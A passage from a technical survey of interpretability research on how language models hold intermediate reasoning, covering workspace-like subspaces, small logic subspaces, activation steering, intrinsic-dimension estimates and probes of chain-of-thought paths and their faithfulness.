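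He and Wu's results also suggest that Claude may normally use its most active J-lens vectors for some tasks that it can still perform after they are ablated. When He and Wu gave their modules a second route for communication, switching off the workspace did almost no damage, even though the transplant showed that the model was using it.

### A workspace without recurrence

In the brain, loops between regions keep information active after a stimulus ends, but a forward pass has no such loops. Dehaene and Naccache call this a key difference. *From cacophony to hierarchy (2026)*, which assesses AI systems against theories of consciousness, likewise counts the J-space as support for a workspace but not for recurrence.

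Two features of transformers partly make up for their lack of loops. Successive layers can take the place of successive moments in time, as when Claude computed 21, then 42, then 49. The text a model writes also becomes input to later forward passes. Neither feature keeps a representation active by itself the way brain circuits do.

Wang and Reid tested whether recurrence matters for the functions of a workspace by comparing Qwen with Ouro and Huginn, which apply the same layers repeatedly. In a test that made the same concept swap in several questions, the replacement answer appeared in 42% of trials in Qwen, 38% in Ouro and 13% in Huginn. If flexible use of a concept depended on this kind of recurrence, Qwen should have scored lowest. Huginn's low score is weak evidence, because the model answered only 44% of the questions correctly before any swap.

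Repeated passes through the layers did change how the models responded to edits. In Ouro, swapping a concept in only one of the last three passes worked in 21 to 29% of trials, compared with 38% when the researchers swapped it in all three. After an early edit, later passes partly rebuilt the original answer from the context.

A concept that Huginn computes early stays readable through all sixteen repetitions, which makes the model seem closer to the brain. However, Huginn recomputes the concept rather than holding it, using the encoded input that it receives again at every repetition. When Wang and Reid removed this input halfway through, the median rank of the correct answer worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition. The comparison therefore shows that an ordinary transformer does not need repeated layers, but neither looped model has the self-sustaining activity that Dehaene and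 Naccache describe.

### An expected result of training

A more general objection is that finding the J-space is no surprise, because any network trained to predict words would develop something like it. Nanda, who broadly accepts the findings, gives the best argument for expecting this. Intermediate results have to be somewhere in the residual stream, and if many circuits produce or use the concept "basketball", sharing one direction is efficient, just as programmers give the parts of a program a common interface.

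Training could also explain why that direction is related to a word. On any one prompt, gradient descent may push the shared direction almost anywhere. But in many contexts the model eventually produces "basketball", so pushes towards the word's output direction add up over training while the others cancel.

This account explains where the J-space might come from, but it isn't evidence against the J-space functioning as a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache find the result more interesting because nobody designed the structure. They suggest that brains and language models may have arrived at the same solution because both need to reuse intermediate results.

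The account also doesn't predict all of the findings. For example, Ostrow and colleagues' theory doesn't guarantee that the J-space will explain so little of the variance, and shared word-like directions don't imply that Claude will continue a Spanish passage in Spanish after a swap that makes it call the language French. Nanda agrees that the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions, but warns against reading too much into explanations that researchers devise after seeing the results.

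He and Wu provide some evidence that training a network to give correct answers doesn't guarantee that it will use a shared channel for reasoning, at least at small scale. Two of their models had the same design and differed only in their training data, yet one combined the message with its own knowledge and the other just relayed an answer. A third model left its workspace almost unused. For large models, Wang and Reid suggest examining copies saved at different stages of training. If the J-space appeared at about the same time as the ability to answer two-hop questions, that would support the idea that models develop it because they need it for unwritten reasoning.

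## Small fixed subspaces for logic and shared meaning

The J-space counts as low-dimensional only because each activation combines few of its vectors. Three studies from 2026 look for a simpler structure that is low-dimensional in the strict, linear sense, with a few fixed directions that do the same job on every prompt. They report subspaces of between 1 and 32 dimensions, in residual streams with 1,600 or more. The number of dimensions depends on how much the task varies, so a small number is less impressive than it looks. For example, a model that only has to decide between "valid" and "invalid" can store its decision in one dimension.

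### Meaning shared by prose, code and mathematics

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, asked whether models represent a rule of inference such as modus ponens in the same way in every notation. The rule can be expressed in English ("If rain makes the ground wet, and it rains, then the ground is wet"), as a Python function, or in symbols, as P → Q, P ⊢ Q. They generated texts about 18 concepts from arithmetic, logic, relations, cause and effect, and space. Each concept appears in six forms (English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps), with three examples per form. They ran the 324 texts through five base models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded the activation at the last token in every layer.

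The distance between two texts' full activations correlated much more strongly with whether the texts shared a form (0.43 to 0.53) than with whether they shared a concept (0.10 to 0.20). The correlation with concept was strongest in the middle layers.

To isolate the concept signal, they averaged the 18 activations for each concept, which largely cancels the differences between forms. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the ten directions along which these 18 averages vary most. Within these ten dimensions, the correlation rose to between 0.32 and 0.37 for concept and fell to between 0.01 and 0.12 for form. A classifier trained on one form and tested on another identified the concept 53 to 72% of the time, compared with 33 to 60% using the full activations and 5.6% by chance.

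The method could only find a small subspace, because 18 averages differ along at most 17 dimensions. Ten of these capture 85 to 87% of the variation between concepts. A benchmark with a thousand concepts might require far more dimensions.

Yuan and Su also built the subspace from some of the concepts and tested it on the rest. In the three models with detailed results, a classifier got 38 to 45% right with three concepts held out, and 29 to 36% with nine. They compare these figures with 5.6%, the chance level for a choice among all 18 concepts. If the classifier chose only among the held-out concepts, chance would be 33% with three and 11% with nine, and the result for three would be little better than guessing.

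### Why replacing less can preserve more

For the study's best-known result, the researchers ran a model on one form of a text, such as the mathematical version, and replaced the last activation with the one from another form of it, such as the English version. They then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same.

| What the researchers replaced | Top ten tokens preserved |
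|---|---|
| The whole activation | 44–56% |
| Ten dimensions from ordinary PCA | 60–74% |
| Ten concept dimensions | 90–96% |
| Ten random dimensions | about 99% |

The score measures how well the original prediction survives, so an experiment that changed nothing would score 100%. This helps explain why a partial transplant scores higher than a complete one.

Suppose an activation has one coordinate for concept and one for form. The mathematical text gives (3, −8) and the English text gives (3.2, 8). Replacing the whole mathematical activation with the English one gives (3.2, 8), and the model starts to predict words that suit English prose. Ordinary PCA picks the form coordinate because it varies more, and replacing only that coordinate gives (3, 8), which is nearly as disruptive. Replacing only the concept coordinate gives (3.2, −8), and the prediction hardly changes.

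*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves a general rule behind this. When an activation is split into parts at right angles, the effects of replacing each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of replacing the whole. If replacing the concept part lowers the score of the original next token by 0.1 and replacing the form part lowers it by 3, replacing both lowers it by about 3.1. Leaving out the form part therefore preserves more of the original token's score.

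The 90 to 96% result shows that the concept dimensions are compatible across forms, but not that they are enough for reasoning. Both texts in each pair are about the same concept, and the researchers chose the dimensions in which such texts agree, so transplanting them changes little. Transplanting random dimensions scored even higher. A more demanding test would take the ten dimensions from a text about a different concept and check whether the prediction changes to match, as it did when Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant". The paper's figures also need checking, because the 95% confidence intervals exclude the averages in all five models. For GPT-2 XL, for example, the average is 90.4% but the interval runs from 82 to 89%.

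Ablation gives somewhat better evidence that models use these dimensions. Deleting them changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.05 to 0.43, while deleting five dimensions selected for form had a larger effect in every model, from 0.70 to 2.02. These figures don't measure whether a model can still reason, because the texts include their conclusions and leave nothing to infer.

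Transplanting the whole activation from English to mathematics preserved 65 to 73% of the top tokens on average, but transplanting it from English to Python preserved only 16 to 22%. Yuan and Su conclude that models separate descriptions of an inference from procedures for carrying it out. However, the score depends on the next token, and the text that follows a line of Python rarely resembles the text that follows a sentence.

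### The smallest subspace that preserves a judgement

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) look for the fewest dimensions with which a model can still do a given task. They were following up on a finding that the human brain has a network specialised for formal reasoning. The two models they test, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, read a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and answer "1" if the conclusion follows and "2" if it doesn't. The models don't write out any reasoning before they answer.

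With the rule "If the desk is cool, then it is pink", there are four basic arguments:

| Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| The desk is cool | It is pink | Yes |
| The desk is not cool | It is not pink | No |
| The desk is pink | It is cool | No |
| The desk is not pink | It is not cool | Yes |

All four use nearly the same words, so a model has to determine how the fact relates to the rule. The set contains 10,720 arguments, with 14 phrasings, many different nouns and adjectives, and versions with negated rules.

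The main tool is a retention test, which reverses ordinary ablation: the researchers keep a small subspace and remove everything else. Let μ be the average activation on unrelated text, and let the columns of U be the directions to keep, at right angles to one another and of length one. The two interventions are

retention: h_new = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

ablation: h_new = μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

For example, suppose h = (4, 1, 5), μ = (1, 2, 1), and the subspace is the first coordinate. Retention keeps the first coordinate and sets the others to their averages, which gives (4, 2, 1). Ablation sets the first coordinate to its average and keeps the others, which gives (1, 1, 5). The researchers apply the edit at every token position in one layer, and the remaining layers run normally.

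For each layer and number of dimensions, they train U so that the model's next-token probabilities after retention stay as close as possible to the original ones. They then look for the smallest number of dimensions that preserves accuracy. Training can miss a smaller solution, so this number is an upper limit. For ablation, they reuse the subspace trained for retention.

The number of dimensions needed fell with depth. Two were enough at layer 22 of Qwen's 36 layers, and one was enough at layer 21 of Gemma's 48. Averaged over the two models, accuracy with only this subspace was 96–99% on three test sets: arguments with new content, new phrasings of the rule, and invented words. Ablating the subspace lowered accuracy from 97–99% to about 50%, which is chance.

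Other abilities showed the reverse pattern. Ablation left almost unchanged the model's factual knowledge, word recall, one-digit multiplication and performance on a version of the Stroop task, in which it must report the colour of the ink and ignore the colour that the word names. Ablation also barely affected predictions for ordinary text. Retention reduced accuracy on these tasks to chance or below and badly disrupted the text predictions.

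Any very small subspace would probably show parts of this double pattern. Two numbers per position can hardly store a list of words or a page of text, so keeping only these two dimensions was likely to ruin those tasks. Removing two dimensions out of 4,096 will also usually leave most tasks intact. The informative result is that removing these two destroys performance on the syllogisms but not on tasks with the same answer format.

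The subspace might only hold the choice between the characters "1" and "2". To test this, the researchers gave the models the same factual questions with the labels 1 and 2 and with the labels A and B. In the last layer they tested in Qwen, ablating that layer's logic subspace reduced accuracy with the labels 1 and 2 to zero but left accuracy with A and B intact. So near the output, the method finds the directions the model uses to write the answer as 1 or 2. At layer 22, ablation left accuracy intact on the factual questions with the labels 1 and 2, so the subspace there must hold something more specific to the logic task.

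The directions that matter also differ from those with the most variance. From layer 6 of Qwen3-8B onwards, a single coordinate accounts for 99.98% of the variance, mostly because of huge values at the first token. PCA on ordinary activations would have put this coordinate first, but the successful later subspaces overlap with it and one other large coordinate no more than expected by chance.

### When training finds a route the model doesn't use

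Training a subspace may find directions that can control the output even though the model doesn't normally use them, a risk that averaging mostly avoids. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this in a tiny network. Suppose two inputs have activations (0, 0) and (2, 0), and later layers read only the second coordinate. Transplanting the part of the difference that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1) turns (0, 0) into (1, 1). The second coordinate now changes the output, although it was inactive for both original inputs.

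Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the training objective can encourage such results. If one part of an activation raises a score by 3 and the rest lowers it by 2, the whole raises it by only 1, and training that rewards a large effect will select the first part. On a benchmark called CausalGym, directions that researchers had trained this way typically scored two to three times as high as the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the directions to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared, so a larger effect is not stronger evidence that a subspace holds the concept.

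Kean and Boix-Adsera train their subspace to reproduce the model's normal output rather than to maximise an effect, which makes an inflated result less likely. This training doesn't rule out a dormant route, and the ablation result doesn't fully rule one out either. In the example above, with μ = (0, 0), removing the diagonal direction from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), which changes the second coordinate as well as the first. They could check for a dormant route by transplanting the subspace's contents from a valid argument into an invalid one and comparing the effect to transplanting the whole activation.

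### Steering towards what two proofs have in common

In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei (2026) looked for directions that English and symbolic proofs of the same conclusion share, and used them to improve written reasoning. They studied five instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. For problems about invented categories (such as "all flurps are red"), they ran each model on an English proof and on the same proof in logical notation, then averaged the activations over each proof.

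They first used PCA to compress each set of averages, keeping 98% of the variance. They then applied canonical correlation analysis, which finds one direction in each set so that the values along the two directions are as strongly correlated as possible across problems. If three English proofs have the values 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, and the matching symbolic proofs have 10, 20 and 30 along the other, the correlation is perfect even though the numbers differ. The method then finds further pairs of directions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The researchers kept 32 pairs and used the directions from the English side to define the subspace.

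While the model writes its chain of thought, they amplify whatever it already has in this subspace, in a single layer:

h_new = h + λ |h| Ph / |Ph|

P is the projection onto the subspace, and λ is at most 0.14. For example, suppose h is (3, 4), the subspace is the first coordinate, and λ is 0.1. The length of h is 5, so the edit adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the first coordinate and gives (3.5, 4).

Steering improved accuracy for every model on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 11 percentage points over the same prompt without steering. The largest gain was for Phi-3-mini on the invented-category problems, PrOntoQA, from 59.6 to 70.6%. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 51.7 to 61.1% on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in ordinary English. Qwen3-4B, a newer reasoning model, improved from 87.2 to 93.2% on PrOntoQA. Some gains are too small to mean much by themselves. For example, Llama 3.2 3B's gain of 2.5 points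 on FOLIO amounts to five of the 203 test questions. Adding three worked examples to the prompt did better than steering in 11 of the 20 comparisons.

On PrOntoQA with Llama 3.1 8B, steering along random directions did not consistently improve accuracy, and steering away from the learned subspace sharply reduced it. The size of the subspace also mattered. With the other settings unchanged, accuracy was 73.0% with 16 dimensions and 75.4% with 32, but 71.0% with 64, close to the 70.6% without steering. The researchers had tuned the layer and steering strength for 32 dimensions, which may have favoured that size.

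Part of the improvement may come from better-organised writing rather than better logic. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B often kept repeating that it couldn't draw a conclusion, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't reach it within 1,024 tokens. Steering shortened the chains that had led to wrong answers by almost ten steps on average, and lengthened the others by about two. Words such as "since" and "so" became more common, and "know" became a third less common. Unlike in the other two experiments, the model writes its steps down here, so the results give little evidence about intermediate steps that it doesn't write down.

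### Steps, task types and subject matter

A subspace that appears to separate kinds of reasoning may instead separate kinds of text. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B that distinguished deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation with 100% accuracy. After they removed everything that a linear model could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance. The fall was inevitable because each kind of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, so removing the dataset information also removed the label. An experiment designed this way cannot show whether a probe has found the kind of reasoning or the source of the question.

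Yuan and Su avoid the simplest version of this problem by writing every concept in all six forms. But their subspace distinguishes concepts such as modus ponens and finding a greatest common divisor, so it may represent what a text is about rather than carry out the inference. The topic's name also appears in some of the texts. For example, the Python function for modus ponens is called "modus_ponens". The most cautious reading is therefore that the subspace represents task type or subject matter, and no result in the study requires a stronger one.

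Yuan and Su consider the subspace universal because the contents of its ten dimensions correlate strongly between models, with averages of 0.79 to 0.92 for each pair. Some of this similarity comes from the method, since they chose each subspace to separate the same 18 groups of texts. *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* compared the subspaces from which benchmark answers could be read in 50 models. Subspaces for the same benchmark were often closely aligned across models, with a similarity of up to 0.87, against about 0.001 for random ones. Subspaces for different benchmarks were nearly at right angles, though those for benchmarks with similar demands overlapped somewhat. Models may therefore have similar subspaces for a particular task without sharing a general subspace for reasoning.

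The subspace that Kean and Boix-Adsera found most likely holds a verdict on whether the argument is valid. Their retention test leaves all earlier layers intact, so those layers can compare the fact with the rule and pass on only the result. In both models, the subspace appears at around the depth where a probe can first distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. In Qwen, a straight line in the two-dimensional subspace separates valid arguments from invalid ones. In a two-dimensional version of Gemma's subspace, activations instead cluster by argument form, so Gemma's subspace may also keep some information about how the model reached the verdict.

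Their test on multi-step problems supports this reading. The models had to follow up to three links between invented categories, such as from "blint" to "snick" to "cump", and judge whether a statement was true. Ablating the logic subspace reduced accuracy, so the subspace contributes to more than the syllogisms. But accuracy also fell when the models kept only this subspace, so it doesn't contain everything a longer chain needs. The evidence comes mostly from Gemma because it normally solves 99% of these problems, while Qwen solves only 74% and chance is 50%.

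The subspace from Fang and colleagues contains a good deal of subject matter. The names and categories in the proofs, such as "Polly" and "shumpus", had the largest share of their activations inside it, ahead of words such as "not" and "every". This is expected, because the method finds anything that two proofs of the same problem have in common, including who the problem is about. On FOLIO, which has no proofs, both versions even ended with the same English sentence giving the correct answer. The correlation between the two versions was also high in the early layers, where the models had processed little beyond the individual words, and it dropped in the middle layers before rising again.

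Yet this subspace also has the best evidence of transfer. The researchers applied the subspace built from PrOntoQA unchanged to LogiQA 2.0, a set of questions from Chinese civil-service examinations, adjusting only the steering strength. Accuracy rose by 3.0 and 4.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B on the two question formats, and by 2.6 and 3.6 points for Phi-3-mini. Llama also gained 3.2 points on ReClor, another reading test that requires logic. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, its accuracy hardly changed (65.2 to 65.0%). Names from invented problems can't explain gains on examination passages, so the subspace must also contain something more general. That could be logical structure or a tendency to write orderly arguments, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish the two.

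### Fixed directions beside the J-space

Deleting the logic subspace from Qwen removes the same two directions on every prompt, whereas a J-space ablation removes vectors selected separately for each activation. But J-lens vectors are already labeled with words, while researchers have to run experiments to work out what a learned subspace means.

One could extract a fixed subspace from the J-lens by keeping only the directions that its averaged Jacobian amplifies most, but Ostrow and colleagues point out that this would not be the J-space. Each J-lens vector is a mixture of all the amplified directions, each weighted by how strongly the Jacobian amplifies it and how well its effect matches the vector's word.

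The two descriptions can both be true of the same model. The J-lens vectors for "valid" and "invalid" span a plane, so if a task requires only those two concepts, a search restricted to that task would find a small fixed subspace. Another task would use other words and therefore a different plane. Finding a subspace that supports one task is thus consistent with the J-space, but it doesn't show that reasoning in general takes place in a few dimensions. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* reports that restoring a shared subspace recovers inference from examples in the prompt, but this is also only one kind of inference.

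Logical reasoning might also happen partly outside the J-space, because it depends on relations that a list of words doesn't express. "If the desk is cool, then it is pink; the desk is cool" and "If the desk is cool, then it is pink; the desk is pink" contain the same concepts. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar distinction in Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, using sentences in which two people swap the roles of agent and recipient. Probes identified the roles almost perfectly from the full activation, but did worse from the J-space component than from a random subspace of the same size. If this holds for logical relations, a model might compare the fact with the rule outside the J-space and put only the result into it.

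Nobody has yet tested this on the logic subspace itself. Gurnee and colleagues did not include syllogisms among the fourteen tasks in their ablation battery, and Kean and Boix-Adsera did not directly compare their subspace with the J-space. For future work, they propose comparing it with the J-lens vectors active during the same task to find out whether the models' logical judgements pass through the shared workspace or bypass it.

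## The shape of reasoning written out step by step

When a model writes out its reasoning, each token takes another forward pass, which produces a new activation at every layer. A 300-token solution therefore gives 300 points at any one layer, and researchers often treat these points as a path through the residual stream. Claims that these paths are low-dimensional usually refer to intrinsic dimension, so they don't imply that the paths lie in a small fixed subspace like the ten-dimensional one for shared meaning.

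### Estimating dimension from neighbours

The usual estimators of dimension measure how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If the points are evenly spread, doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours along a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 1,024 in a ten-dimensional region. In a high-dimensional region, most neighbours therefore lie near the limit of the search, at almost the same distance from the point.

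Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, use a standard formula based on this fact. Let r_1 be the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, r_2 the distance to the next, and so on up to r_k. For a single point, the estimated dimension d satisfies

1/d = average of ln(r_k / r_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1

For a whole set, they average the right-hand side over all the points before inverting it. With three neighbours, the formula gives:

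| Distances to the three nearest neighbours | Average logarithm | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 2, 2.8, 4 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 3.8, 3.9, 4 | 0.038 | 26 |

Three neighbours are too few for a reliable estimate, so Zhang and colleagues use 20. Even then, the estimate can mislead because they have at most 1,500 points per layer. If that many points filled a ten-dimensional ball evenly, a region holding 20 of them would have a radius about 65% of the ball's, because 0.65¹⁰ is roughly 20/1,500. In 100 dimensions, it would be 96%. Regions this large reach past the edge of the ball, where there are no points. The neighbour count then grows too slowly with distance, and the estimate comes out too low. The error is largest when the true dimension is high, which is the possibility researchers need to rule out.

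Another problem is that tokens from the same response aren't independent samples. If a path takes each step in a new random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, its steps are almost at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance covered after m steps is about √m. The number of points within a given radius then grows with the square of the radius, as it does on a flat surface. With 20 neighbours the formula estimates about 2.4 dimensions, although the path uses a new dimension at every step. Real activations don't behave exactly like this, because they also depend heavily on the current token, but a low estimate could still come partly from using consecutive tokens. Sampling tokens from different texts would avoid the problem.

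### Low estimates without a comparison to ordinary text

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest survey of such paths in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*. They recorded the activation at the latest token, in every layer, while models answered MMLU questions. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, along with Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The researchers estimated the dimension separately for each response, using a variant of the formula that also accounts for the distances among the neighbours. The estimate fell with depth, in many cases to below 10.

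The baseline was the set of fixed input vectors for the words in each model's vocabulary, whose intrinsic dimension was close to the full width of the stream. But this comparison changes several things at once, because the input vectors belong to thousands of unrelated words and haven't passed through any layers, while each path consists of successive tokens on one topic.

Ma and colleagues also shuffled the order of the tokens and tried prompts that called for little or no reasoning. They report that these controls did not reproduce the stable, compact paths, but they give no numbers. The formula, as they describe it, depends on the distances between points and not on their order, so shuffling can't have changed the estimate.

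Lower dimension didn't go with better reasoning. The researchers therefore combined it with two other quantities in a single score:

score = ln(D_vocabulary) × V / exp(0.1 × D_path)

D_vocabulary and D_path are the two intrinsic dimensions, and V measures how widely a response's activations spread. The score's rank correlation with benchmark results exceeded 0.9. However, V and D_vocabulary both tend to rise with the width of the stream, and wider models are usually larger and better at benchmarks. The researchers compared the full score with versions that omitted some of its parts, but not with model size. They describe the score as correlational.

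Zhang and colleagues found the lowest dimension in the middle layers instead. They pooled up to 30 tokens from each of 50 GSM8K solutions and reported this dip rather than a particular number. They saw the same pattern in three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

To find out what the middle layers represent, they gave the models word sequences that follow rules such as ABBA, which gives "cat dog dog cat" in one vocabulary and "oil pig pig oil" in another. They trained a classifier on one vocabulary to identify the rule from what a layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other. It worked best in the middle layers, where the last visible word was harder to recover, so these layers seem to represent the pattern more than the particular words. Although the low-dimensional region is at a similar depth, this doesn't show that it contains the rules, because the models were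 reading these sequences, whereas the dimension estimates came from written solutions to arithmetic problems.

Their causal tests don't close this gap. They scored attention heads by how much the heads' activity over time carried information jointly rather than separately. In Gemma, removing the highest-scoring heads lowered GSM8K accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing the lowest-scoring heads lowered it least. This is evidence that the high-scoring heads matter, but testing the low-dimensional region would require editing the region itself.

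Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem of successive tokens by comparing activations from 256 different problems at the same place in the solution. The problems were nested true-or-false expressions, which Ministral 3 8B evaluated in a fixed format. Two estimates of dimension stayed around 10 throughout. One uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. The other, the participation ratio, is a linear measure that equals 10 if the variance is divided equally among ten directions, so this result, unlike the other two, also bears on whether the activations lie near a small linear subspace. But the problems share a template and differ only in their truth values and operators, which leaves the activations few ways to vary.

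None of these three studies estimates the dimension of ordinary prose, such as a news article of the same length sampled in the same way. Ma and colleagues' prompts that involve little reasoning come closest, but the paper reports no estimates for those prompts. The low estimates therefore describe text that models wrote under particular conditions, and may be no lower than estimates for any other coherent text. The estimated dimension also rose when Ma and colleagues added more types of question to their set.

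### Step numbers and the path of a solution

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, followed the path at a coarser scale, with one activation per reasoning step. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and a version trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The models labeled the steps of each GSM8K solution "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. The researchers recorded the activation just before each label and just before the marker that introduces the answer. For each step number, they then trained a probe to distinguish that step from all the other recorded positions.

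Later steps became easier to distinguish in deeper layers. For step 5, accuracy in the earliest layer ranged from 58% to 77% across the three models, and it passed 90% only after layer 6. Accuracy for step 1 was above 99% in every layer, which is unsurprising because the position before "Step 1:" is the end of the prompt, where the text is the same for every problem.

The probes usually kept more than 90% accuracy when applied to another version of the model, and reached at least 85% on MATH-500 and MMLU. On solutions written without a prescribed format, accuracy was 83 to 93%, compared with 59% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The lower figures are hard to interpret. Solutions averaged four or five steps, plus the answer marker, so a classifier that always predicted "not this step" would be right about 80% of the time unless the test set was balanced.

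Sun and colleagues show that activations contain information about progress through a solution, but not that this information is low-dimensional in any of the three senses. Although they call the regions for different steps subspaces, a linear probe needs only a flat boundary between one group of points and the rest, and such a boundary can exist in a space of any dimension.

### Predicting wrong answers

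In the final layer of the instruction-tuned model, activations moved almost equally far between the first two steps in correct and incorrect solutions, by 170.1 and 169.8 units. Between the last step and the answer marker, they moved 115.0 units in correct solutions and 101.6 in incorrect ones. A classifier trained on activations from the end of the solution to predict whether the answer would be wrong reached its best ROC-AUC, 0.87, at layer 29. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, it rates the incorrect one as more likely to be wrong 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

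The figure of 0.87 comes from a single training run. Averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Information available to the classifier | ROC-AUC in the best layer |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.65 |
| Logit-lens readouts at the step boundaries | 0.77 |
| Activations from the end of the solution | 0.85 |

Balancing the data by length lowered the result only slightly, so the greater length of solutions to hard problems doesn't explain it. The classifier uses the activation just before the answer marker, after the model has written its steps, although Sun and colleagues call this mid-reasoning prediction. Predictions from the first few steps averaged only 0.61 to 0.63.

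The classifier also transferred poorly. Its ROC-AUC was 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU, and 0.60 on GSM8K solutions without the prescribed format. The last result is the most informative because the problems came from the same dataset and only the way of writing had changed. Much of what the classifier learned therefore seems specific to the format rather than a general signal of error.

### Steering a solution back to the usual path

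To test whether the path affects the answer, the researchers used PCA to compress the activations of correct solutions to 128 dimensions, then averaged them at each step. When a new solution strayed too far from this average path, either at one step or cumulatively, they moved its activation towards the average along the 32 main directions.

Accuracy rose from 75.4 to 83.0% on problems that had taken six steps (13 more correct answers out of 171) and from 67.7 to 75.4% on those that had taken seven (5 more out of 65). It hardly changed on shorter problems. The gains therefore rest on few problems. The improvement is causal evidence that the edit can help with longer solutions, but Sun and colleagues report no control that moves activations equally far in random directions, so the benefit may not depend on the average path in particular.

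A second intervention changed the length of solutions. The researchers calculated the average difference between activations before a step and activations before the answer marker. Adding this difference made the model finish sooner, and subtracting it made the model continue. Moderate edits changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, while strong ones sent the model into repetitive loops. These results show that the edits can influence when a solution ends, but not that they control the reasoning itself.

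Detecting errors was easier than correcting them. When the researchers prompted the model to write another step only if the classifier predicted a mistake, the model corrected 26 of 90 wrong solutions but made 14 correct ones wrong, raising overall accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

### When the sub-answers appear

A model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write plausible steps that played no part in finding it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested whether this happens in nine open models from the Qwen2.5, Yi, Llama and Mistral families, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". For every token position and layer, they trained one probe to read the value of A and another for B.

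In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the written solution began predicted B correctly 50% of the time and A 18% of the time. Both figures rose to at least 97% during the solution, and each value usually became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it. The other models showed the same order. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't require, probes never predicted its value with more than 44% accuracy. So the models could partly predict a one-step result from the question, but the complete chain of results was readable only once they were writing.

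These probe results don't show what the answer depends on, so the researchers also tested that. In a block of four layers, they replaced the activations for one equation with activations from a different problem and checked whether the model gave the other problem's result. The replacement often changed the answer when the equation was in the written solution, but had little effect when it was in the question. The influence came mostly from recent text. To write "B = 5", for example, the model relied on "B = 2 + 3" in its own solution rather than on the same equation in the question.

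This is causal evidence that the model uses its written steps, and it fits the finding that J-space ablation harms Claude's written reasoning less than its direct answers. But the researchers kept the preceding text of the solution fixed during each transplant. If that text already contains "A = 1 + 5", the model has little need to use the question again. The experiment can't show how much activations from the question shaped the steps in the first place, which Kudo and colleagues say is outside their scope. It also doesn't show that written reasoning is faithful on questions a model could answer from memory.

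### Values that stay readable but become less separable

Because a probe may still find a value after the model last uses it, Chun and colleagues also used a stricter measure called manifold capacity. For each sub-expression, they divided the activations by whether its value was true or false, then calculated how many random dimensions are needed for a flat boundary to separate the two groups. Manifold capacity is 2 divided by this number, so it is 0.1 if 20 dimensions are needed and 0.02 if 100 are needed.

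In Ministral 3 8B, the capacity for a sub-expression rose just before the model wrote its value, then fell almost to the level expected by chance. It rose again, though less, when the model used that value to evaluate a larger expression. Probes could still read the value with more than 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two sub-expressions. The researchers describe this as a difference between information the model retains and information that is ready for use.

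The same rise and fall appeared in Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20b. It also appeared when Ministral read a paragraph about an applicant, compared details such as age and income with thresholds, and combined the results. Writing in free sentences instead of a template didn't remove it.

The second rise might occur only because the model is about to repeat the earlier value in its text. To test this, Chun and colleagues told Ministral to write asterisks in place of the line that combines the earlier values. The capacity for those values still rose, so preparation for writing is an unlikely explanation, though the test changed only the text, not the activations. The researchers conclude that the model needs the values to be separable to combine them. Showing this would require editing the activations to make the values less separable and finding that the next result is then wrong.

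The directions that separate true from false also changed. A value's direction when the model first computed it was mostly at right angles to its direction when the model used it later. When the model combined two values, however, it used one fairly constant direction for the left-hand value and another for the right-hand value, wherever they occurred in the expression. Part of the structure is therefore a small set of directions that the model reuses, moving each value into one of them only when that value is needed.

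### Deleting the structure of a solution

The steps of a solution also depend on one another. Step 4 may combine the results of steps 1 and 3 without using step 2, for example. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, looked for directions that represent this kind of structure and then deleted them. They started with small branching diagrams, in which a model had to write the shortest path between two points. After reducing the activations for those points to ten dimensions with PCA, they trained a matrix B to satisfy

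|B x_i − B x_j| ≈ number of links between points i and j

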